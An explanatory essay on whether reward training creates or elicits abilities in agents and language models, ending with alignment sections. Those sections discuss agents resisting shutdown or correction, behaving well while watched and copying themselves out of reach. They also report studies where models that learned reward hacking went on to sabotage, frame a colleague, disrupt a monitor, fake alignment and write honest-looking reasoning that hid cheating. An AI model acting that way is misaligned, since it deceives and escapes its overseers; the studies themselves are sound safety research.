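In *Analyzing Visual Representations in Embodied Navigation Tasks*, Wijmans, Straub and colleagues (2020) trained agents with cameras to find objects, such as a fridge, in a realistic copy of a home. They divided the objects at random into two sets, A and B, and trained some agents to find only the objects in A and others only those in B. Then they showed all the agents' networks the same images and measured how similar the networks' internal activity was, ignoring differences that didn't affect the information in that activity.

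Two agents with the same reward end up with somewhat different networks if they start from different random settings. Agents trained on different objects differed no more than that. The researchers got similar results with three random divisions of the objects, four other environments and another type of network. They also took the visual part of a network trained on A, froze it, and trained a new decision-making part to find the objects in B. This took less experience than training a whole network from scratch, so the visual part had learned something useful for other goals.

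The researchers put about 80% of the network's adjustable numbers in the visual part to get a meaningful result. With a larger decision-making part, the agent could do the task even if its visual part was random and never learned. The bigger limitation is that both rewards were for finding household objects, and a robot that looks for fridges needs similar eyesight to one that looks for chairs. It would be more surprising if a robot rewarded for keeping the rooms warm developed the same eyesight.

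Letcher and colleagues compared goals that have less in common. In MountainCar, a standard test problem, a weak car has to rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill. The researchers trained one agent on four target positions and another on four target speeds. Both agents learned to estimate the value of each action, the return they could expect after taking it. From these values, the researchers worked out each agent's implicit model of how the car moves.

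Suppose γ = 0.9 and an action is worth 0.81 for some goal. If the action leads to a state that gives no immediate reward, the value of that state must be 0.9, because 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If only one state has a value of 0.9, the action must lead there. If two states do, their values for this goal don't show which one the action leads to, but their values for another goal may differ. With enough goals, the values can identify a single model of the environment.

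The models from the two MountainCar agents were almost identical, about 42 times closer to each other than to the car's real behaviour. This is good evidence that different rewards can lead to similar knowledge, but it also means the models shared most of their errors. The rewards can't easily explain these shared errors, which may come from the network, the training or the method of extracting the models. MountainCar also has only two variables, position and speed. Each affects the other, so an agent can hardly predict its return for one kind of goal without learning about both.

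Another experiment makes it less likely that the extracted models' accuracy came mostly from the extraction method. Letcher and colleagues trained a robot arm with two joints to reach four positions with its fingertip. Across networks of different sizes, agents that earned more reward yielded more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and error. New policies trained entirely inside an extracted model were also nearly optimal at unfamiliar goals, including moving the joints at particular speeds. The original agent contained the information needed for these goals, but the researchers had to extract it and train a new policy to use it.

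Each of these agents had four goals, so the results are partly about the reading in which an agent has many rewards at once. The number of goals that is enough to recover an accurate model depends on the environment. In a small grid world of four rooms, one goal was enough when every move had a predictable result. The researchers used four goals when wind sometimes blew the agent off course, and 20 when there was random teleportation. They also prove that in some environments with chance events, no single reward has values that identify the model, even if one knows the values for every policy and discount rate. The proof is only about what one can recover from the values, so it doesn't rule out that an agent with one reward learns more in some other part of its network.

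Other evidence suggests that different goals can produce larger differences in ability. *Paleoinspired Vision* (2024) describes an experiment in which simulated agents evolved eyes, neural processing and behaviour together. Some had to navigate, others had to tell food from poison, and others had to track objects. The different tasks led to different visual systems, and an eye good enough for navigation may not be able to tell food from poison. Silver and colleagues describe abilities so broadly that all these agents could be said to have acquired vision, which gives little information about what each agent can do.

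The learning algorithm can also affect what a network learns when the reward stays the same. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained two nearly identical networks to find the goal in a maze. One used DQN, an algorithm that learns the value of each action, and the other used PPO, which adjusts the policy directly. Both solved the maze. The DQN network learned to represent two places similarly if they had equivalent positions in the maze's structure, such as matching junctions on either side, whereas the PPO network did so if the same action was best in both.

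DQN and PPO also collect experience differently, so Halvagal and colleagues tested a third algorithm that collects experience like PPO but learns values like DQN. Its network resembled DQN's, which suggests that the difference comes from what the algorithm learns to estimate. On a selection of Atari games, algorithms that learned the structure of the environment also transferred better to new tasks. Two experimenters comparing the same rewards in the same maze could therefore reach different conclusions about which abilities emerge because one used DQN and the other used PPO.

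## Language models trained with reward

The agents that played hide-and-seek and Sokoban started with random weights, so whatever they could do came from their training or their design. Before a language model is trained with reward, it has already learned during *pretraining* to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of human writing, which includes textbooks, proofs and people correcting their own mistakes. If reward training then makes the model better at mathematics, it may have created a new ability or only elicited one that the model already had.

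### Rewards for checkable answers

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the model gets a problem whose answer a program can check, such as an equation to solve or a function to write. It writes its reasoning and a final answer. The reward is 1 if the answer matches the known one, or if the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. The state is the problem plus the text the model has written so far, and each action adds another piece of text.

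*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an algorithm that compares several answers to the same problem. Suppose the model answers a problem 16 times and is right four times. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The algorithm subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives 1.73 for a right answer and −0.58 for a wrong one. It then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

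DeepSeek used this algorithm to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The company started with a pretrained model and skipped the usual stage of training it to imitate worked solutions. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to putting the reasoning between markers that separate it from the answer. DeepSeek prompted the model to reason before answering, but the reward did not depend on how it reasoned.

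The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers, well above the average score of human competitors. The model also began to write much longer answers. It increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches, and at one point in training its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased. In one example, it stopped partway through solving an equation with nested square roots and started again from the first line.

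*DeepSeek-R1* goes slightly too far in attributing the longer answers entirely to the model's own adaptation, because both length and accuracy jumped when the company doubled the maximum length late in training. But a higher limit only makes longer answers possible, and the reward favoured them only when they were right.

This looks like emergence, because nobody specified the self-checking. The designers supplied the final answers, much as they would supply labels for object recognition, but a final answer may be a single number, while the reasoning is thousands of words long. But the abilities were fairly narrow. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was poor at general writing and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. To make the more useful DeepSeek-R1, the company added examples of conversational reasoning and separate rewards for helpfulness, harmlessness and keeping to one language.

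### What the models could do before

Finding out whether reward created the self-checking requires looking for it in the pretrained model, or *base model*, which has had no reward training. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled 2,048 answers from a base model to the hardest AIME problems. Some were correct solutions with long chains of reasoning in which the model reflected on its own work.

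A single attempt would usually miss such solutions, so Yue and colleagues measured *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems. After reward training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second, so pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%. But with 128 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, since its chance of solving each is 1 − 0.95¹²⁸, or about 0.999, while the trained model solves only the first.

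The real models followed this pattern. Trained models did better with one attempt, but as the number of attempts grew, the base models caught up and overtook them on every benchmark. With 128 attempts, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems in one mathematics benchmark than its trained version. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered pass@256. The base models could also solve nearly all the problems that their trained versions could.

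A model can reach the right number by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to school mathematics problems that it rarely solved. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one solution used valid reasoning. They found the same pattern in programming, where it is very hard to pass all the tests by guessing. They conclude that reward training makes a model find correct reasoning more often, but that the base model limits what it can find. By contrast, training a small model on solutions written by a stronger one enabled it to solve problems it could not solve before.

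Pass@k is a generous definition of ability, though. With enough attempts, any problem with a nonzero chance of success counts as solved, even if the model produces random text. Yue and colleagues accept this, but point out that the base models needed only hundreds or thousands of attempts. Still, few people would say that a student who solves a problem once in a thousand attempts can do it. Raising that rate to nine in ten may be elicitation, but a skill is useful mostly because it is reliable.

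A model's gains from training with reward also depend on how it behaves beforehand. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models did poorly at first. After identical training, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

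Before training, Qwen already checked its results and abandoned failing approaches much more often than Llama did. The researchers therefore gave Llama examples of these habits, written by another model, and repeated the reward training, after which Llama matched Qwen. Examples that reached wrong answers worked as well as correct ones, but examples filled with meaningless placeholders left Llama at 30–35%. Llama had therefore lacked the habits, and correct solutions or more room to write could not explain the improvement.

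Reward still affected which habits survived. When the examples showed four habits, training strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened working backwards from the target and splitting the problem into steps. This fits Roitblat's remark that reward can only select among existing actions. But training lasted only 250 steps, so the result doesn't show that Llama could never have discovered the habits from reward.

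### Random and wrong rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, used random and wrong rewards as controls when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that specialises in mathematics. It started with 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, and improved with every reward they tried:

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
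| The answer the model itself gave most often before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (each answer had an even chance of a reward) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a marked box | 13.8 |

Only 7.7 of the 29.1 points therefore depended on the reward being tied to correct answers. Other model families responded differently. The two OLMo models made large gains only with correct rewards, and random or wrong rewards mostly left Llama models no better or made them worse.

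Shao and colleagues attribute part of the difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write Python code in its answers, although it couldn't run the code. Before training, it wrote code in 65% of its answers, and these were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training with any of the uninformative rewards, it wrote code in about 90% of answers or more. If accuracy had stayed the same both for answers with code and for answers without it, a rise to 90% would have increased the overall score by only about 8 points, to 57.6%. The model must also have become more accurate on at least one of these two kinds of answer, or learned something else, such as putting its answer in the place that the scoring program checks.

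Random rewards can have a consistent effect, even though they should discourage a habit as often as they encourage it. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute this to *clipping*, which limits how much a single update can change the probability of a piece of text. If the limit is 20%, a probability of 0.02 can rise only to 0.024, but a probability of 0.9 can never reach its limit of 1.08, because no probability exceeds 1. Clipping therefore restricts increases in the probability of rare text more than common text, so random updates can strengthen what the model already tends to write.

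Other researchers suspect that the model had already seen the test problems. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while a Llama model could do so for 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment with newly generated calculation problems. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, but random and wrong rewards produced little or none. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that such rewards make the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

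Neither explanation has settled the question. *Checking the Checkers* also describes a third, that the clipping effect is too small to explain the gains and that strong models may benefit from random rewards regardless of model family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a more basic criticism, that several papers, including this one, report lower scores for their starting models than other evaluations do, which makes the gains look larger.

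The disagreement matters less on problems written after the model was trained. On the 2025 AIME, Shao and colleagues found that correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. A correct reward seems to matter most when the model can't rely on what it has memorised.

The amount of pretraining also matters. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applied reward training to copies of an OLMo model saved at different stages of pretraining. With correct rewards, later copies improved but early ones barely did. Some copies from the middle of pretraining reached high accuracy with random rewards. The reward for correct answers was the same for every copy, so its effect must have depended on what the model had learned from text.

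### Problems the base model never solves

If reward only strengthens what a base model already does occasionally, it should not help with problems the model never solves. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RL Grokking Recipe* with a programming language they invented, so no model could have seen it in pretraining. The language is based on Manufactoria, a computer game about factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. A typical task was to write a program that accepts only tapes containing a certain sequence of colours.

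On one family of 100 test problems, the starting model solved none with 128 attempts at each. Rewarding it only for programs that passed every test did not improve it, because every reward was 0. The researchers then gave partial credit for the share of tests passed. This alone produced almost no complete solutions, but it gave the model a better starting point. When they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose rapidly to nearly 100%.

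This is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit set by the base model, at least if the limit is what the model can do in 128 attempts. It also shows that a short training run can mislead, since one stopped after 400 steps would have looked like a failure. But the reward needed careful design. Partial credit measures how close a program is to succeeding but doesn't show how to write it, so it is less explicit than a script but more helpful than a reward for success alone. The model could also already program in other languages.

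*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning can help create abilities, but objects to crediting reward alone. In the strongest cases, reward is combined with search, interaction or new information, which changes what the model tries. Silver and colleagues might agree, because their agents also learn by interacting with an environment.

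A model can also learn a new skill by combining old ones. For example, a model that can double each letter of a word and can reverse a word could learn to do one after the other, turning "ab" into "aabb" and then "bbaa". Yuan, Chen and colleagues report in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that models can learn to combine skills in this way when trained with reward, and they describe a test based on transforming strings. Similarly, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* that trained models could solve Countdown puzzles with more numbers than they had seen in training, and puzzles whose solutions had a structure they hadn't seen.

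*OMEGA* (2025) had less success. It trained models on separate mathematical skills, often to an accuracy above 69%, but they usually failed when a problem needed two skills together. They scored near zero on most problems that needed a new kind of strategy. *Composition-RL* (2026) instead rewarded models for solving pairs of linked problems, where the second needs the answer to the first. This raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three problems from 40.3% to 69.4%. Models may therefore need rewards for combining skills before they learn to do it. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills.

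Even a reward for combining skills may not teach a model to combine them. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models trained on chains of three to five problems improved a lot if they had earlier imitated solutions to two-part chains, but models that had learned only the separate skills didn't improve at all. The paper notes that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result. The models with only the separate skills may have failed to improve because a model that never completes a chain has no successful attempts to learn from. Partial credit removed the same obstacle in Manufactoria.

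### From poker to mathematics

All the rewards so far were for tasks much like those in the tests. A more direct test of the emergence claim is whether training on one reward improves an ability that seems unrelated to it. *SPIRAL* (2025), by Liu, Yu and colleagues, trained language models on noughts and crosses, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, a two-player game with a three-card deck. Each model played against itself, was rewarded only for the result, and saw no mathematics problems during this training.

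The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on eight tests, six of them in mathematics, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training on one small game, poker, produced nearly the whole gain, raising the average to 43.4%. Imitating 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised it to only 39.7%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved much less, from 23.9% to 25.9%.

Liu and colleagues think the models learn habits of reasoning from the games. In Kuhn poker, a player who holds the lowest card and faces a bet will lose 2 chips by calling and 1 by folding, so comparing the cases shows that folding is better. Late in training, the models worked through cases in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions. They calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. The similar figures for working through cases are consistent with the habit transferring from games to mathematics, but pretraining had also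 included plenty of mathematics, so poker may have encouraged a habit the models already had.

Some of the improvement might also be in how the models present their answers. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, studied four models that were trained on mathematics and seemed to improve on multiple-choice tests in other subjects. Public scoring programs showed an average gain of 22.5 percentage points, but some of these programs missed correct answers written in a sentence. The base models often answered that way, while the trained models more often put the answer in a marked box. When Lyu scored the same answers with a program that recognised both forms, the average gain was 4.0 points.

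Lyu didn't test the SPIRAL models, and found almost no such effect in a larger pair of models. But the SPIRAL models also wrote their moves in marked boxes, so they may have had the same advantage. The imitation-trained model presumably learned this format too, so the further 4.8 points that self-play added are harder to explain by format.

The games also allow a rough comparison of different rewards. Three models, each trained on a different game, played Pig, a dice game that none of them had practised. Against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, all three won more than 97% of games, while the base model won 0.2%. Much of that gain may have come from learning to make legal moves rather than from a shared ability, because an ordinary version of the model trained to follow instructions also won 97.6%. When the three played each other, the poker model won 91.7% of its Pig games and the negotiation model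 won 1.1%. The poker model had more practice with probability, so the choice of reward did affect what the models learned.

### More environments

Most recent work on agents increases the number of environments instead of looking for one that is rich enough. *Agent-World* (2026) trained models to use software tools in up to 1,978 environments and tested them on four sets of tasks. The average score rose from 18.4% with no environments to 38.5% with all of them. Gains were large up to about 500 environments and smaller after that.

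*EnvFactory* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Going from 50 to 75 environments improved performance on unseen tool tasks more than going from 75 to 85, though the second step added fewer environments. Each version of the model had supervised training as well as reward, so the improvement can't all be due to reward.

In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) kept total computing power fixed while adding more kinds of environment, drawn from a pool of 200 that required the model to interpret images. Performance didn't rise steadily, and sometimes fell. Training on 30 environments, chosen to cover many abilities without conflicting with each other, could work better than training on all 200.

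To see why mixing environments caused trouble, they compared models trained on one environment each with a model trained on all of them. The mixed model's score was 10.7% lower when the environments used images, but only 1.3% lower when they used text. The tasks had the same rules in both formats, so the rules alone couldn't explain the conflict. This complicates the idea that training on many rewards makes a model general, because the environments may compete for the same network.

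The kind of variety matters too. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation* (2026) compared 25,000 real programming problems with 20,000 artificial ones, spread over four environments with different tasks, such as working out a program's output or its input. The artificial problems led to better results in mathematics, which neither set covered. The two sets differed in source as well as variety, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that agents need environments with different rules, because more tasks under the same rules don't prepare them for a change of rules. Many studies wouldn't detect this weakness. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) points out that most studies test agents on tasks and interfaces similar to those used in training.

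One approach is closer to Silver and colleagues' idea of a single complex world. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) reports better generalisation from training models on general tasks inside a computer that they had to explore. Much of the variety comes from what the models can do with the computer. "Elicit" is an apt word, however, because the models had already been trained on a great deal of text about computers.

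### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Silver and colleagues argued in 2021 that a system trained only on human examples would be limited to what people already do. *DeepSeek-R1* makes the same argument about imitating human reasoning. Mathematics now has an example of a system that went further. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof, found with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof came with 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (Hindustan Times, *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct a day later, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

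No human text contained this proof, so pretraining on human writing doesn't confine a model to what people already know. But the 2021 argument was about human data alone, and models like Claude also learn from reward. Claude also had a human partner, Alpöge, who says in TechRadar's *Claude helps Anthropic mathematician solve a 167-year-old math problem* that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The work took six weeks, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*.

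This success is compatible with both the elicitation view and the emergence view. A supporter of the elicitation view could explain much of it by search. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. Its chance of writing the whole proof correctly in one attempt is about 1 in 10⁴⁶. But if a checker tests every step and the model can retry the ones it gets wrong, it needs only about 1,100 step attempts in total. A model could therefore reach a new result through steps within its existing abilities. A supporter of the emergence view could reply that choosing which steps to attempt is the hard part, and that a model learns to choose well through reward.

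Researchers could separate them by giving a version of the model without reward training the same problem, proof checker, human help and computing power. If it also found a proof, the reward would have added little that was essential. If it failed, that would suggest reward training contributed to the original result, but it would not show whether reward could have produced the proof without human mathematics to build on.

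## What the two claims imply for alignment

*Alignment* is the problem of making sure a system uses its abilities for what people want. The problem arises whether those abilities come from reward, text or design, but it looks different under the two claims.

When a designer encodes a behaviour as a reward, safety depends on writing the right reward. Under the 0 and −1 reward, a perfect learner follows its script exactly, so the kitchen robot is as safe as the script. If the script includes pouring water on burning oil, the robot will make the fire worse. But it won't invent new ways of doing harm, and a careful owner could find the mistake by reading the script.

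Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, call a reward *deontological* if it is based directly on the agent's actions, as this one is. A *consequentialist* reward, such as the one for cleanliness, is based only on outcomes. With a consequentialist reward, a designer can ask for a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one, but then can't check the method in advance. The emergence claim is mostly about consequentialist rewards, because they leave the agent to work out what to do.

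### Capable agents with bad goals

If the emergence claim is right, a badly chosen reward may still produce a capable agent. The pebble collector could learn engineering and persuasion from a reward that nobody would want a powerful system to pursue. Unlike a mistake in a script, which makes a robot do the wrong thing, a mistake in a reward for outcomes can make it very good at achieving the wrong outcome.

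Silver and colleagues suggest that whether intelligence develops "may often be orthogonal" to the agent's goal, meaning that many rewards in many environments may produce similar abilities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already used the word for a related idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, such as counting the grains of sand on an island. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

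Bostrom's thesis is about which agents are possible, so it could be true even if nobody could ever train an intelligent agent with reward. He warns in a footnote that a combination of intelligence and goal may be possible without being easy to build, so we might know how to make a system intelligent but not how to give it the goal we want. Silver and colleagues' remark about what training produces makes this problem more pressing, because it implies that ordinary training could produce intelligent agents with many different goals, including bad ones.

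Bostrom argues that a brilliant pebble collector might never decide that pebbles aren't worth the trouble, because by intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still plan perfectly. Even if there are moral truths that would motivate anyone who understood them, an agent might plan very well without understanding them.

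Bostrom's second thesis, *instrumental convergence*, is that agents with very different final goals will have reasons to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. A pebble-collecting agent will collect no more pebbles if it is switched off, and fewer if its goal is changed to collecting shells. It therefore has a reason to prevent both, even though its reward is only for pebbles. Silver and colleagues use the same reasoning to predict that many different rewards will produce memory and planning. If the reasoning holds for abilities, it should also hold for resistance to correction. Turner and colleagues' theorem on power-seeking suggests a more limited version of this conclusion.

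### How much a safe reward has to specify

The obvious remedy is to choose a better reward. Marklund and colleagues try to measure how much information a designer would have to give the agent. In their model, the designer has true preferences between outcomes but can give the agent only a *proxy*, an approximate reward fixed in advance. The agent then learns how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

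Marklund and colleagues compare two ignorant robots. A humanoid robot with an untrained network will probably just fall over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly chosen reward might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. On this account, the second robot is dangerous because it is competent. They call an outcome catastrophic if it is worse than a threshold set somewhere between these two outcomes.

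In their simplest case, every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to bring about. Let s be the share of outcomes that are safe, p the probability that the agent can bring about any particular outcome, and v the probability of a safe result that the designer wants, where v is greater than s. The proxy then has to contain at least

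(1/p) × [v log₂(v/s) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − s))]

bits of information about the designer's preferences. Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe, the agent can bring about one in a million, and the designer wants an even chance of safety. The part in square brackets is about 4, so the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. The agent will choose whichever attainable outcome has the highest proxy reward, so the designer has to provide good alternatives for a great many situations.

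Four million bits is only half a megabyte, but the result depends heavily on the numbers assumed. For a coding agent, an outcome is a long record of requests, data and test results. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one safe outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of alternatives.

The weakest assumption is that knowing how good one outcome is tells the agent nothing about any other. An owner who dislikes smashed plates will probably dislike smashed glasses too. A second theorem assumes the agent generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement may still be enormous. But the agent in that theorem learns nothing about one group from another, and a system trained on a lot of human writing might do much better.

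They also prove a more encouraging result, called Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, even a proxy with very little information can make an agent more useful than an untrained one, provided that something limits how hard the agent optimises. Developers already limit optimisation by penalising a language model for moving too far from its pretrained version, or by stopping training early. Under the theorem, a suitable limit exists, but a designer would still have to find it, and it may make the agent less capable.

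### Changing the reward later

Both theorems assume that the designer fixes the reward before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues suggest that updating the reward from human feedback might avoid the problem without limiting the agent's abilities.

Silver and Sutton's proposed reward function, which adapts to each user's goal, would work in a similar way. In what they call *bi-level optimisation*, the agent optimises measurable signals while user feedback, the higher-level goal, determines which signals count. A small amount of feedback could then guide a large amount of learning.

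Silver and Sutton apply this to Bostrom's example of an AI that turns everything into paperclips. If people became worried, the reward would change before the agent used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to people revising the goals they set for each other when somebody games them, and they admit that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". They also accept that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene. But they expect the physical world to slow AI self-improvement somewhat, because a drug trial, for example, can't be finished overnight.

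In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) agrees that powerful AI will probably learn mainly from experience, but thinks this plan would fail. One reason is *specification gaming*, or *reward hacking*, in which an agent gets reward for something its designer didn't want. An agent rewarded for a user's heart rate, sleep and steps could force the user to exercise, or attach the step counter to a paint shaker. If the reward also included the user's feedback, the agent could pressure the user into giving good feedback.

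Byrnes argues that bi-level optimisation doesn't solve this. Suppose the reward combines 100 signals, and a second learning system adjusts their weights in response to feedback. If every combination leads to dangerous behaviour when a powerful agent pursues it, choosing between them doesn't help. Byrnes gives examples but doesn't prove that every combination is dangerous, so a safe one may exist, and he challenges others to write it down.

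Byrnes's argument about timing is stronger. Developers now train an agent, see what it does, switch it off if they don't like the result, and change the reward. He expects this to keep working for a while. But an agent that plans well enough will foresee the change and treat it as another obstacle. It might behave well while people are watching and copy itself somewhere they can't switch it off. Silver and Sutton's plan depends on the paperclip maker remaining correctable after it becomes capable of serious harm, and they don't explain what would keep it correctable.

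A designer could reward only short-term results, such as the user's fitness over the next hour. That would give the agent less reason to scheme, but Byrnes points out that it would also lose the long-term planning that makes such agents attractive.

Byrnes doesn't apply all of this to today's language models. They learn much of their behaviour from human text, so he regards their apparent kindness as some evidence that they aren't secretly indifferent to people. He expects this evidence to become less reassuring as more of their abilities come from reward.

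### Goals that nobody specified

The argument so far has mostly assumed that an agent tries to get its reward. Alex Turner, who led the work on power-seeking, argued in 2022 that this assumption is usually wrong. During training, reward strengthens whatever processes in the network led to it. This changes how the agent thinks and acts, but it doesn't necessarily make the agent care about reward.

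Suppose the kitchen robot gets its reward when an inspector finds the kitchen clean. It might come to pursue clean surfaces, the inspector's approval or an empty sink. If these always occurred together in training, the reward would be the same whichever one the robot pursued. And if the robot never altered the inspector's score sheet in training, reward never strengthened any tendency to do so. Turner therefore thinks designers should stop looking for a reward that is safe to maximise and instead work out what kinds of thinking their training produces.

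Byrnes gives the example that many people avoid highly addictive drugs because they don't want to become addicted, even though the drugs would strongly activate their brain's reward system. Some people with an addiction take medicine that makes alcohol or opioids less rewarding. They have acquired goals that conflict with their brain's reward signal, and they act to change the signal. Most of us approve of this, but a designer might not want an AI system to edit its own reward function to protect goals it picked up in training.

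Some researchers replied that Turner's point wasn't new. Researchers studying networks that learn to pursue their own goals had already stressed that nobody knew how to make an agent pursue a specified reward. Others agreed with him about the mechanism but thought he had gone too far, because the reward is still one of the few tools designers have for shaping an agent, and a better reward should usually help. Turner answered that nobody can tell whether a reward is better without knowing how it affects the agent's thinking. He also accepted that some agents do aim at reward because their designers program them to search for the plan with the most reward.

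If Turner is right, both claims give designers less control than they seem to. The encoding theorem is about optimal policies, but a trained robot might follow its script in every situation it has practised and do something else in a new one. Byrnes calls a similar failure in an agent's goals *goal misgeneralisation*. Under the emergence claim, abilities will arise because they are useful for getting reward. Goals may arise in the same way, without anyone specifying them. An agent could then have all the abilities its reward requires but use them for something else.

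This gives less reason to expect an agent to seize control of its reward, but it makes the agent's actual goal harder to predict. It also limits what Marklund and colleagues' theorem implies about current systems, which developers often train and then leave unchanged. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such systems don't explicitly maximise a reward when people use them, but leave open whether the systems behave as if they did.

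### What models learned from cheating

Experiments on language models provide some evidence about unintended goals. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of models that learned to cheat on coding tasks by passing the tests without solving the problem. Golechha, Black and Bloom describe the method in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The Anthropic researchers first told models about possible cheats, in the prompt or through training on invented documents such as news articles and blog posts. They then trained the models with reward on tasks where the cheats worked. Golechha and colleagues repeated the study at the UK AI Security Institute because they couldn't tell whether the result applied beyond Anthropic's own models.

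Anthropic's models went on to misbehave on unrelated tests. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov describe the effect as strong and consistent, and say it included sabotage, helping malicious users and pretending to be aligned. Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, giving the models varied safety training based on human feedback, and *inoculation prompting*, which means telling a model during training that cheating is acceptable there. Inoculation prompting is the most interesting because the model can still get reward for cheating, so what it learns from the reward must depend partly on how it understands what it is doing.

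Golechha and colleagues used openly available models and programming problems. As a control, they gave models the same training with the cheats disabled. The table shows how often two Olmo models misbehaved after learning about the cheats from documents and then being trained with reward. Each model had two runs.

| Model and run | Average of six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
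|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

One test, about framing a colleague, accounts for much of each average, so the misbehaviour was far from widespread across the tests. Compared with the control, the increase was clear for the larger model but less clear for the smaller one, whose control version had also become slightly more likely to misbehave. In two of the four models studied, the documents alone increased misbehaviour before any training with reward, which Anthropic hadn't found. Some of the effect may therefore come from what models read about cheating.

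Golechha and colleagues also penalised models for moving too far from their starting point, one of the limits that Marklund and colleagues recommend. The models still learned to cheat, but with a larger penalty they more often wrote reasoning that made them appear to be solving the problem honestly. They misbehaved less on other tests, but their cheating would have been harder to detect by reading their reasoning.

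Yudelson and Ivanov didn't tell their two models about any cheats. Both models discovered some themselves and used them on new tasks, but showed almost no other misbehaviour. Telling a model during training that cheating was terrible, while still rewarding the cheating, didn't change this. The same models did become broadly misaligned when trained to imitate bad examples, so they weren't immune to misalignment.

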